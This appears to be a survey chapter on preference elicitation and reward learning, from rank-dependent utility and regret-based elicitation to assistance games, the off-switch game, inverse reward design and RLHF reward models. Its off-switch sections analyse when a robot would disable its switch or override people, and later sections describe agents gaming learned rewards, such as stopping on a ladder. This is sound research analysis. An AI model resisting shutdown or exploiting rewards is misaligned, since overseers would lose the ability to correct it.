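$$RDU(L)=\sum_i u(x_i)\left[\varphi(\Pr(\text{at least } x_i))-\varphi(\Pr(\text{better than } x_i))\right]$$

If φ leaves every probability unchanged, the bracketed term is the probability of $x_i$ and the formula gives expected utility. For a gamble that yields a single prize x with probability p and nothing otherwise, the formula gives φ(p)u(x).

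Suppose someone treats 80% as 0.61, 25% as 0.29 and 20% as 0.26. The first Allais preference now requires v > 0.61 and the second requires v < 0.26/0.29, or about 0.90, so a person with v = 0.7 makes both choices. But a program that treats their first answer as a response to an ordinary bound query raises its lower bound on v to 0.8, which excludes the correct value.

Hines (2011), in *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, shows that the standard procedure can fail for people whose choices follow cumulative prospect theory, which weights probabilities and treats gains and losses separately. His alternative, the Gamble Equivalence Method, is compatible with both this theory and minimax regret. He tested it on simulated users and left experiments with people for later. Perny, Viappiani and Boukhatem (2016), in *Incremental Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Under Risk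 with the Rank-Dependent Utility*, represent both the utility function and the weighting function by smooth curves that never decrease. They begin with the case where the program already has the utility function.

Learning two functions at once is difficult because each answer depends on both. Gilbert and colleagues avoid this by using a different model, weighted expected utility, which gives every outcome a second number w as well as its utility u. A person prefers lottery p to lottery q when

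$$u(p)\,w(q) > u(q)\,w(p)$$

where u(p) and w(p) are averages over the lottery's outcomes. If both averages of w are positive, the person simply prefers the lottery with the higher ratio of u to w. If w is the same for all outcomes, this is expected utility again.

Gilbert and colleagues rescale money so that $4,000 is 1 and use u(x) = x² and w(x) = 1 − √x. These functions fit the Allais choices:

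| Lottery | Average u | Average w | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | 0.563 | 0.134 | 4.20 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 4.00 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | 0.141 | 0.784 | 0.18 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.25 |

In both choices, the riskier option's average u is about 42% higher. Its average w is also higher, because it is more likely to pay nothing. In the first choice, its average w is 49% higher, which is enough to make the certain $3,000 better. In the second, it is only 2% higher, because both lotteries will probably pay nothing anyway.

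The model also allows separate questions about u and w. The worst outcome has u = 0 and w = 1, so when a person compares a lottery with getting that outcome for certain, the condition is just that the lottery's average u is above zero. To make the answer informative, the program mixes the lottery with a reference outcome that is even worse, such as a loss of money. Comparisons with getting the best outcome for certain, which has u = 1 and w = 0, give information about w in the same way. Each answer is a linear constraint on one of the two functions.

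In tests with sets of 1,000 lotteries, the guaranteed bound on the loss fell below 0.05 after 15 questions on average. With questions about single outcomes, which are easier to answer, it took 22. In both cases the actual loss reached zero after ten questions, although the two functions were still far from known. But the simulated users followed the model exactly. The method also has to start with two questions in which users state an exact probability of indifference, the kind of question that bound queries were meant to replace.

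A better description of people's choices doesn't determine what an assistant should recommend. The person with v = 0.7 treats 80% as 0.61. If that weighting is a mistake, the assistant should correct for it and recommend the 80% chance of $4,000, since 0.8 is more than 0.7. If the assistant is supposed to choose as the person would, it should recommend the certain $3,000. Gilbert and colleagues count the Allais choices among "rational decision behaviors", which supports choosing as the person would. Someone who accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms as standards for good decisions would favour correcting for the weighting.

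### A test with students looking for a flat

In *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2010) tested regret-based elicitation on 40 people. UTPREF helps students find rental accommodation. It models the user's preferences with a generalized additive model, many of whose parameters are still unknown, and recommends the flat with the smallest max regret. They wanted to know whether this leads to good recommendations, whether users understand and accept minimax regret, and whether questions that are strictly correct for a generalized additive model produce more accurate assessments.

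In *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, Boutilier (2009) summarises a user study that he and Braziunas had under review, apparently this one. Participants were very satisfied with the process and found minimax regret understandable and reasonably intuitive, though they accepted some types of question more readily than others. The program reached nearly optimal choices with much less time and effort than people needed to search even a small database themselves.

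These findings are encouraging, because earlier tests had shown only that the computation works. More surprisingly, Boutilier concludes that additive models are unrealistic but that the machinery needed to elicit generalized additive models soundly, including local questions that hold neighbouring attributes fixed, is "overkill". If he is right, errors from asking simpler questions may matter less in practice than the theory suggests, at least for renting a flat. They could matter more for a choice with higher stakes or stronger interactions between attributes.

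### Features that users define themselves

Even an easy question can be put in the wrong terms. A car catalogue lists airbags, brakes and tyres, but a buyer may just want a safe car. Boutilier gives three examples of what "safe" could mean. One buyer cares about front and side airbags, rear-passenger crash ratings and child restraints. Another wants particular brakes, high-performance tyres and automatic fuel shutoff. A third looks for airbags, stability control and certain categories of tyre. No single "safe" attribute in the catalogue would suit all three.

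Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani, in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, first presented in 2010, treat the user's definition as another unknown. Let c(x) be 1 if product x satisfies the definition and 0 otherwise. The utility of x is then

$$u(x;w,c)=r(x;w)+w_b\,c(x)$$

where r is the utility of the catalogue attributes, w contains the user's unknown weights, and $w_b$ is the bonus for satisfying the definition. The program keeps a feasible set W of weights and a set V of definitions that are consistent with the user's answers. Max regret now allows for the worst combination of the two:

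$$MR(x;W,V)=\max_{w\in W}\,\max_{c\in V}\,\max_{x'}\left[u(x';w,c)-u(x;w,c)\right]$$

Suppose a buyer is comparing three cars. The program has each car's utility apart from safety, and a range of 4 to 8 for the bonus a safe car receives. The buyer may define a safe car as one with side airbags, one with stability control, or one with both.

| Car | Safety equipment | Utility without bonus | Max regret |
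|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 14 | 6 |
| B | Side airbags | 12 | 3 |
| C | Side airbags and stability control | 7 | 5 |

B is the best recommendation for now. It would lose the most if the buyer doesn't consider it safe and the bonus is 8, since C would then be worth 15 and B only 12.

The program asks, "Do you consider car B to be safe?" If the answer is yes, B is worth at least 16, more than A or C could be, and the program can stop. If the answer is no, A is worth 14, B is worth 12, and C is worth between 11 and 15. Asking whether the buyer prefers A or C then identifies the best car. The program doesn't need to determine whether stability control would be enough without side airbags, because no available car has that combination. It doesn't need the exact bonus either.

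Learning either the whole definition or all the weights first could therefore waste questions. Boutilier and colleagues choose which kind of question to ask by splitting the current max regret into two parts. Reward regret is the rival's advantage on the catalogue attributes, and concept regret is its advantage from the bonus. In the example, C's reward regret against B is 7 − 12 = −5 and its concept regret is 8. Concept regret is larger, so the program asks about the definition, provided an answer could give new information. When reward regret is larger, it asks the user to compare two products.

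Comparisons are harder to interpret when the definition is unknown. Suppose the buyer says at the start that they prefer C to B. C is worth 7 plus the bonus. If B were safe too, it would get the same bonus and be worth 5 more than C. So we can infer from the answer that B isn't safe and that the bonus is more than 5. In general, the program needs four conditional constraints for each comparison, one for each combination of safe and unsafe products. It is simpler to ask the user to compare two products and say whether each is safe, but that takes three questions.

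The experiments used random problems with 20 yes-or-no attributes and about 2,100 possible products. Minimax regret started at about 60% of the rival product's utility. Alternating between the two kinds of question halved it within about 12 questions. The actual loss fell much faster, to around 2% of the initial regret after ten questions, and the program found the best product after about 30 questions on average. With longer definitions, minimax regret was still about a sixth of its starting value after 100 questions.

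Surprisingly, the method also did better than choosing each question to guarantee the greatest immediate reduction in regret, and it picked a question in half a second rather than a minute. As the seven-outcome example showed, looking only one question ahead can be a mistake. Boutilier and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with simple definitions, which required a product to meet every condition on a list. They acknowledge that it still needs to be tested with real people and richer definitions.

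### Soft attributes

Some words cannot be defined in terms of the catalogue. Boutilier's example is a "cute" car, which people may judge differently. For features like this, Boutilier and colleagues suggest collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's preferences from those of other users.

Boutilier worked on this approach at Google with Christina Göpfert and others, in a 2022 paper on soft attributes, such as how funny or thought-provoking a film is. A collaborative filtering system represents each film and each user by a vector, or list of numbers, and predicts that a user will like films whose vectors match their own. Göpfert and colleagues use films that people have tagged with a word to find a direction in the vector space that corresponds to the word. They call this direction a concept activation vector, a term from earlier research on interpreting neural networks.

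For example, suppose the direction for "funny" is (0.6, 0.8). A film at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.56, while one at (0.3, 0.9) scores 0.90. If a user shown the first film asks for something funnier, the program can move its estimate of what they want in that direction and recommend the second.

The method distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Two people may rank films by funniness in the same order but differ on how funny a film must be to be called funny. They may also mean different things by "funny", such as slapstick and dry wit, and the program then finds a separate direction for each sense. The method doesn't require anyone to define the word, but it needs many other people's tags and ratings. The 2010 method can start with a single user, as long as the catalogue contains the attributes that matter to them.

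### Language models as interviewers

Large language models can let people answer questions in their own words. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas had language models interview people about the articles they would like to read, their moral judgements and the rules for a valid email address. The interviews often produced more useful information than participants gave by writing their own instructions or labelling examples. Participants also reported that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

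A plain prompt gives the model no explicit way to calculate what a question is worth, but several later methods do. In 2024, Zhiyuan Hu and colleagues had a model propose questions, simulate the possible answers several steps ahead, and choose the question expected to remove the most uncertainty. This raised the success rate by an average of 38% across several models compared with direct prompting. The tasks were guessing games, medical diagnosis and troubleshooting, each of which has a fact to discover.

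David Austin and colleagues applied a related idea to recommendations in the same year. Their program keeps a probability distribution over the user's utility for each item and updates it by checking how well the item's description agrees with what the user has said. It selects an item to ask about using a rule from Bayesian optimisation that balances promising items against uncertain ones, and a language model writes a question based on that item. They scored each recommendation list 1 if the right item was first, ½ if it was second, and so on, with zero if it was outside the top ten. After ten turns with simulated users, their method averaged up to 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the best language model working from a prompt alone.

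In 2025, Deepro Choudhury and colleagues again found that choosing questions by expected information gain greatly outperformed direct prompting, both in guessing games and in inferring users' preferences. But unlike the expected value of information, expected information gain can be high for a question whose answer can't affect the decision, such as one about the user's utility for tea when the coffee robot has no tea. These methods are most useful for recommendations when the uncertainty they reduce is closely tied to the choice.

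The 2025 Google paper on clarifying questions, which Boutilier co-wrote, trains the model instead of adding a calculation during the interview. It starts with a complete user profile, generates questions that the profile answers, and removes those answers one at a time. The model learns to reverse this process by asking questions that recover the missing information. It thereby learns to ask broad questions before specific ones, which is a natural order for a conversation. But because the training target is the profile, the model can get credit for recovering a detail that would never change what the system recommends.

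## Assistants that do not know the goal, from 2014

Behaviour, like interviews, can provide evidence about preferences. Someone who walks to the kitchen every morning probably wants coffee, and an assistant that has watched them do it can start the machine without asking. To do this, the assistant has to infer the preference from the behaviour, then act on a conclusion that may be wrong.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

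An ordinary planning program computes the best policy for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning is the reverse problem of finding a reward function that would make observed behaviour optimal. According to lecture slides from McGill (2024), Rudolf Kalman posed a version of the problem in control theory in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first version for Markov decision processes in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

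Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and let a₁ stand for whatever action the person takes in each state. Following the derivation by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the person's behaviour is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

in every state. R is the list of rewards, $P_a$ contains the transition probabilities under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state if the person carries on as before. So the condition requires the person's action to lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would.

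Many reward functions pass this test. In the earlier hallway example, each step in the kitchen earns c and each step in the mailroom earns m. A person who goes to the kitchen shows only that c is at least m. The rewards could be 1 and 0, or 1 and 0.99. They could also both be 0, which makes all behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added a second criterion, which favours rewards that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin. With rewards between 0 and 1, this criterion selects c = 1 and m = 0, even though the person may like sorting mail almost as much as making coffee.

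A robot that only has to do the same job in the same place as the expert doesn't need to recover the expert's reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a program can perform almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward function, without recovering that function. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the program only has to produce each feature as often as the expert does, because its policy then has the same value as the expert's for any weights.

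The ambiguity matters when the situation changes. If the kitchen closes and the robot can either sort mail or tidy up for a known reward of 0.5, it should tidy up if m is 0 and sort mail if m is 0.99. The conditions on the rewards are linear, so they define a feasible set like the ones Regan and Boutilier used, and a single bound query about m would determine which task to choose.

### Helping someone with a hidden goal

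*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) combined this kind of inference with planning. In the model, a person picks a goal from a finite list and starts working towards it. The assistant observes the state of the world and the person's actions but not the goal. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the person's total reward. This is a partially observable MDP. Like the utility function in Boutilier's elicitation model, the goal is the hidden part of the state and never changes during the task.

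When the person takes action a in state s, the assistant updates the probability of each goal g by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid \text{history}, a) \propto P(g \mid \text{history})\;\pi(a \mid s, g)$$

Here π(a | s, g) is the probability that a person with goal g would take action a in state s. Until the program has data about the individual, it assumes that people are roughly rational and makes this probability proportional to exp(K·Q), where Q is the action's value for that goal. A larger K means the person is assumed to make fewer mistakes. Suppose the person is equally likely to want gold, food or wood, and would step east with probability 0.8, 0.5 or 0.1 for those goals. After the person takes one step east, the probabilities of the three goals are 57%, 36% and 7%.

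Finding the assistant's best policy is PSPACE-complete, which researchers believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. But Fern and colleagues found a simple strategy with a strong guarantee for assistants that only make suggestions, such as opening a door or offering a shortcut to a folder. They assume the person accepts any suggestion that suits the goal and loses nothing from a bad one. At each step, the assistant suggests the action that suits the largest share of the remaining goals, weighted by their prior probabilities.

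Every rejection then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. If the goals that the suggestion suited held at least half of it, the rejection rules them out. If they held less than half, the goals suited by the action the person took instead can't hold more, and only those goals remain. A goal with prior probability p therefore leads to at most log₂(1/p) rejections. With 226 equally likely goals, the limit is seven.

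Twelve graduate students tried the assistant in two computer games. In a grid of rooms with doors, it reduced the number of actions by about 55% compared with the shortest route without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game, it saved about 64%. A third test simulated a user looking for files among 226 folders. The new assistant reduced the average number of clicks to 1.23, from 1.37 with an existing prediction program, partly because it also considered folders the user had never opened.

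Fern and colleagues' main simplification is that the person acts as if the assistant weren't there. They treat the person as part of the environment, with a fixed policy for each goal.

### A person who also teaches

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a second player alongside the robot, in what researchers now usually call an assistance game. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, and a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) that both players receive. The parameter θ describes what the person wants. The person observes θ at the start, while the robot has only a prior distribution over its possible values.

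Because they share a reward, the robot tries to get coffee for the person rather than for itself, and the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and then the robot makes many more. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each.

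Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, because they are worth 1.04 and one of each item is worth 1. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two items are about equally valuable and makes 50 of both, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.04 less, but the robot's are worth 3.2 more. Making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two paperclips leads to a total of 92θ, so one of each is better when θ is below 51/92, or about 0.55. By symmetry, it is better than making two staples when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45.

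A robot that assumes the person is only trying to earn reward would conclude that θ is 0.5. The mistake is harmless here, but it shows why inverse reinforcement learning can infer the wrong reward from someone who is trying to teach. In a larger test, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then took over. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after demonstrations designed to teach than after ones designed to earn as much reward as possible. An expert tended to go straight to the best spot and stay there, while a teacher also visited the second-best one.

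Boutilier's elicitation POMDP also has a hidden utility function, but its user only answers questions, which doesn't change the world. In an assistance game, every action can both change the world and provide evidence about the utility function, and the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it. Both approaches average over possible utility functions, so those functions must be on a common scale.

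The second player makes planning harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a single-agent POMDP can still represent the game. They imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ and gives both players instructions. The person's instructions must specify an action for every possible θ, so with five actions and ten values of θ there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sets of instructions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. The method also allows for people who aren't perfectly rational.

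A real person and robot have no coordinator, so if several pairs of policies are equally good, the person may follow a policy from one pair and the robot a policy from another. Boutilier had studied this problem in 1999 for teams of agents.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop people from turning it off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied whether the robot's uncertainty about the goal removes that reason.

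The robot is considering an action whose utility for the person is unknown. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the off switch. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
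| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Deferring is best because the person blocks the action only when it is bad. The gain of 0.4 is the expected value of the information in the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it strictly gains if it considers both good and bad results possible.

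Deferring is better for the robot only if the person's choice depends on whether the action is good. If the person tossed a coin instead, deferring would be worth 0.1, compared with 0.2 for acting.

Real people fall somewhere between these cases. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e$$

which is better than acting only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, deferring is worth p − e and acting is worth 2p − 1. The robot therefore defers when e < 1 − p, which means that the person has to be wrong less often than the robot would be on its own.

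Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action of utility U is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)}$$

With β = 1, the person is wrong 27% of the time about an action worth 1 or −1, but 5% of the time about one worth 3 or −3. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors and proves that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

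### When the robot becomes sure

The condition e < 1 − p also exposes a weakness. As the robot learns, p may rise to 0.99, and the robot will then override anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time. Even with a perfect judge, deferring gains only 0.01, so the robot would act without permission if waiting lost slightly more than that.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that a robot should sometimes become less deferential. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't let the toddler switch it off on the road, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. This is a good reply when the robot's confidence is justified, but people most need the off switch when the robot is wrongly confident.

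Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a person of limited rationality who sends messages about their preferences, possibly at a cost. They confirm that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask for oversight, and learns from rewards when to ask. Its incentive to defer no longer depends on built-in doubt about what the person wants, but it will defer only as reliably as it learns to from those rewards.

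A prior that excludes the truth causes a worse problem. Suppose the robot's prior says the action is worth either 1 or 0.2, but the true value is −1. If the person presses the switch, the robot can only interpret this as a mistake. It will therefore disable the switch if it considers the person even slightly unreliable. Further evidence can't correct the error, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

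The obvious remedy is a broader prior, which Fern and colleagues' result shows can work well. If the assistant starts with the wrong probabilities, the limit on rejected suggestions becomes log₂(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the true goal. A uniform prior keeps this limit small even for long lists of goals, but the true goal must be on the list, because q has to be above zero. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a list, and point out that an incomplete one can still be useful. That is reasonable for finding folders, where a missing goal means a few extra clicks, but much less reasonable for an off switch.

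### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually give a robot one reward function, which amounts to a prior that rules out all others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating the written function as evidence about the intended one. A designer typically checks that the reward produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind, so the written reward is informative about those situations but may be uninformative about others.

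*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption in terms of a training environment M. The designer is more likely to write a reward r̃ if the behaviour it produces in M is good according to the true reward r*. A standard way to express this is

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{return under } r^* \text{ of the behaviour that } \tilde r \text{ produces in } M\right]\right)$$

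where a larger β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns a prior over true rewards into a posterior.

A mail robot's designer writes a reward that subtracts 1 for every move. The test building has carpets and tiles, but the robot's new building also has a corridor with wet paint on the floor. The reward includes no penalty for stepping in paint. Since the test building had no paint, the designer would have written the same reward whether paint mattered or not, so the robot learns nothing about paint from the missing penalty.

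Suppose the robot's prior gives a 10% chance that crossing the paint costs 20 and a 90% chance that it costs nothing. Crossing would save four moves and cost 2 on average, so a robot that maximises expected reward walks through the paint. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. A robot that judges each route by its worst case would take the detour. Their experiments suggest that this approach can reduce harmful side effects, but the same caution could make a robot avoid a harmless new carpet.

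More evidence from the designer would reduce the need for such caution. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the program treats these rewards as independent observations of one true reward and combines them. This was easier for designers than writing a single reward for all the environments, and it led to better performance.

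### AssistanceZero

Early experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, so it was unclear whether the approach could handle the range of things people want. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested it on a building task in the video game Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person has a house plan that the assistant can't see. Both can place and break blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and they share a reward of 1 for each correct change and −1 for each incorrect one.

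An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, barely helped. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but they warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by keeping the person from building.

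The AssistanceZero algorithm learns to predict the person's goal separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and can compute the result of each move, but an assistant is not given the person's goal or next action. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict both from the history so far, and uses the predictions in its search.

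The network predicts which of ten block types belongs at each location. This takes 11,000 probabilities, whereas no computer could store one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The 11,000 are enough to calculate expected rewards because the reward is a sum over locations, like an additive utility function. A goal whose parts interacted strongly would be harder to handle.

To train, the assistant also needs a model of the person it will help. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions with five people and compared eight such models. Models of a nearly rational player finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42% in the same time. Models that only imitated people were too slow. The best assistants were trained with models that combined imitation with planning, and the worst with models of a nearly rational player.

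Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant with one that had learned to predict human builders and then to imitate an expert helper. The first three columns of results come from tests with a simulated person and houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training. The last gives the average helpfulness rating from 16 real participants, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Person's building actions | House completed | Built by the assistant | Rating |
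|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – | – |
| Imitation | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | – | 4.0 |

Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each of the three assistants, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were also impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others.

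These results largely answer the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve. They are weaker evidence about how the method performs when the assistant's prior is wrong, because the training and test houses came from the same collection and every participant had an exact plan to follow. The method trains the assistant against a fixed model of the person, so it is closer to Fern and colleagues' model than to the full game, in which the person also adapts to the robot.

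Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a user who has a written description of a task, and the assistant would talk to that user without seeing the description. Another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An accurate judge would still give a low reward to an assistant that fooled the user. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear.

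## Rewards learned from human comparisons, from 2017

Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from what people do, but few people can demonstrate a robot's backflip or the ideal answer to a medical question. Saying which of two attempts is better is much easier. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised a way to train agents from such comparisons, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have since used the method to train many well-known chatbots.

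People compare pairs of responses. A program then fits a reward model to these comparisons, and the model gives any response a number. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses get high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

This is utility elicitation with comparison queries, but it leaves out two things that Boutilier's methods depend on. The program usually doesn't choose its questions by their effect on a decision. It also keeps only the best-fitting reward function and discards the others consistent with the answers, so it can't calculate how much the person might lose if the fit is wrong.

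### From choices to numbers

The standard reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. To fit the model, the program finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 people out of 100 chose A, the best-fitting difference is ln(73/27), or about 1.

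Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, as with a utility function. Doubling every reward changes the predictions, in this case from 73% to 88%, so these numbers have a unit that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities lack. The unit matters in training because the algorithm maximizes the reward minus the penalty for moving away from the original model, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty.

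### Two sources of scale

A standard gamble measures strength of preference by the risks a person will accept, while the Bradley–Terry model measures it by how often people disagree or make mistakes. The two methods can give different results.

Suppose a user picks coffee over juice 73% of the time and juice over tea 73% of the time. The fitted rewards are 2 for coffee, 1 for juice and 0 for tea, so juice is halfway between tea and coffee. But the same user might like juice as much as a 90% chance of coffee and a 10% chance of tea, which gives juice a utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 for tea to 1 for coffee. This user would choose juice over a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of tea. A robot that maximises the fitted reward would choose the gamble, because its average reward is 1.4 and the reward for juice is 1.

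The two scales agree if the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in utility, in the way the formula assumes. They diverge when raters easily notice a trivial difference or often miss an important one. If 99% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, the fitted difference is 4.6. If only 60% prefer an answer that doesn't recommend a dangerous dose, because many raters miss the danger, the fitted difference is 0.4. The reward model then penalizes the spelling mistake about eleven times as much as the dangerous dose.

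If raters never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only a ranking, and a ranking can't determine whether the robot should risk spilling the coffee. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a version of this for the usual model and connect it to the need for lotteries in utility theory. They note that Joar Skalse and colleagues had avoided the problem by assuming that people compare lotteries over histories.

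Marklund and Van Roy (2024) point out in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that comparisons of long histories can also measure how much a user values an outcome. Suppose coffee is worth 1 and tea 0. A user who reliably prefers ten days of juice to nine days of coffee and one of tea reveals that juice is worth more than 0.9, provided that rewards add up over days. This scale, which comes from trade-offs over time, matches the one from the standard gamble only if the user is also risk-neutral about the total reward, an assumption built into any model that sums rewards.

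### What people judge in a short clip

Christiano and colleagues showed people short clips of an agent's behaviour and assumed that people judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during it. But a clip usually stops before the task is finished, and people may also consider where the agent has ended up.

Suppose every step costs a delivery robot 1. One clip shows it taking two steps towards its destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that people choose either clip half the time. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one:

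$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

V* is the value of a state if the agent acts optimally from then on, and Q* is the value of taking a given action first and then acting optimally. Each step away from the destination adds 2 to the robot's regret, one for the step and one for undoing it. The clip in which the robot moves away has a regret of 4, and the clip in which it moves towards its destination has none. Applying the logistic function to the difference gives a prediction that 98% of people prefer the second clip.

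Knox and colleagues tested both models with people recruited online. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move normally cost 1 or 2. They then compared pairs of three-step clips. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

| Model | Average loss on new choices | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
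|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the losses into probabilities using the geometric mean. Regret predicts people's choices better, but neither model predicts them well. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to work out, which puts regret at a disadvantage because it assumes that people can recognise good decisions. Both models led to nearly optimal driving when there was plenty of data, but regret did so more often when there was less.

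Partial return also has a weakness that more data can't fix. Changing the robot's reward from −1 to +1 per step adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so it doesn't affect the predicted choices. But with +1 per step, the robot maximizes its total reward by never arriving.

The models' predictions also differ when luck affects the outcome. Someone who judges by results prefers a clip in which a person buys a winning lottery ticket to one in which the person sensibly keeps the money, while someone who judges by regret prefers the reverse. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

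### Mistaking prospects for rewards

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge by regret but the program's model of their choices uses partial return. The program then learns each action's advantage, Q* − V*, and uses it as a reward. When actions have deterministic results, the advantage is the true reward plus a shaping bonus with potential V*. This bonus doesn't change the best policy, so the mistake is harmless if the program learns the advantages exactly and the environment stays the same.

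Regan and Boutilier warned that people asked about rewards may confuse them with values. This is much more dangerous than confusing reward with advantage. An advantage measures how an action changes the agent's prospects, so an agent rewarded with it gains nothing by pacing back and forth. Value measures the prospects themselves, so an agent that receives it as a reward can keep collecting it by staying in a promising place. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a case from Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People apparently preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key, and the trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there.

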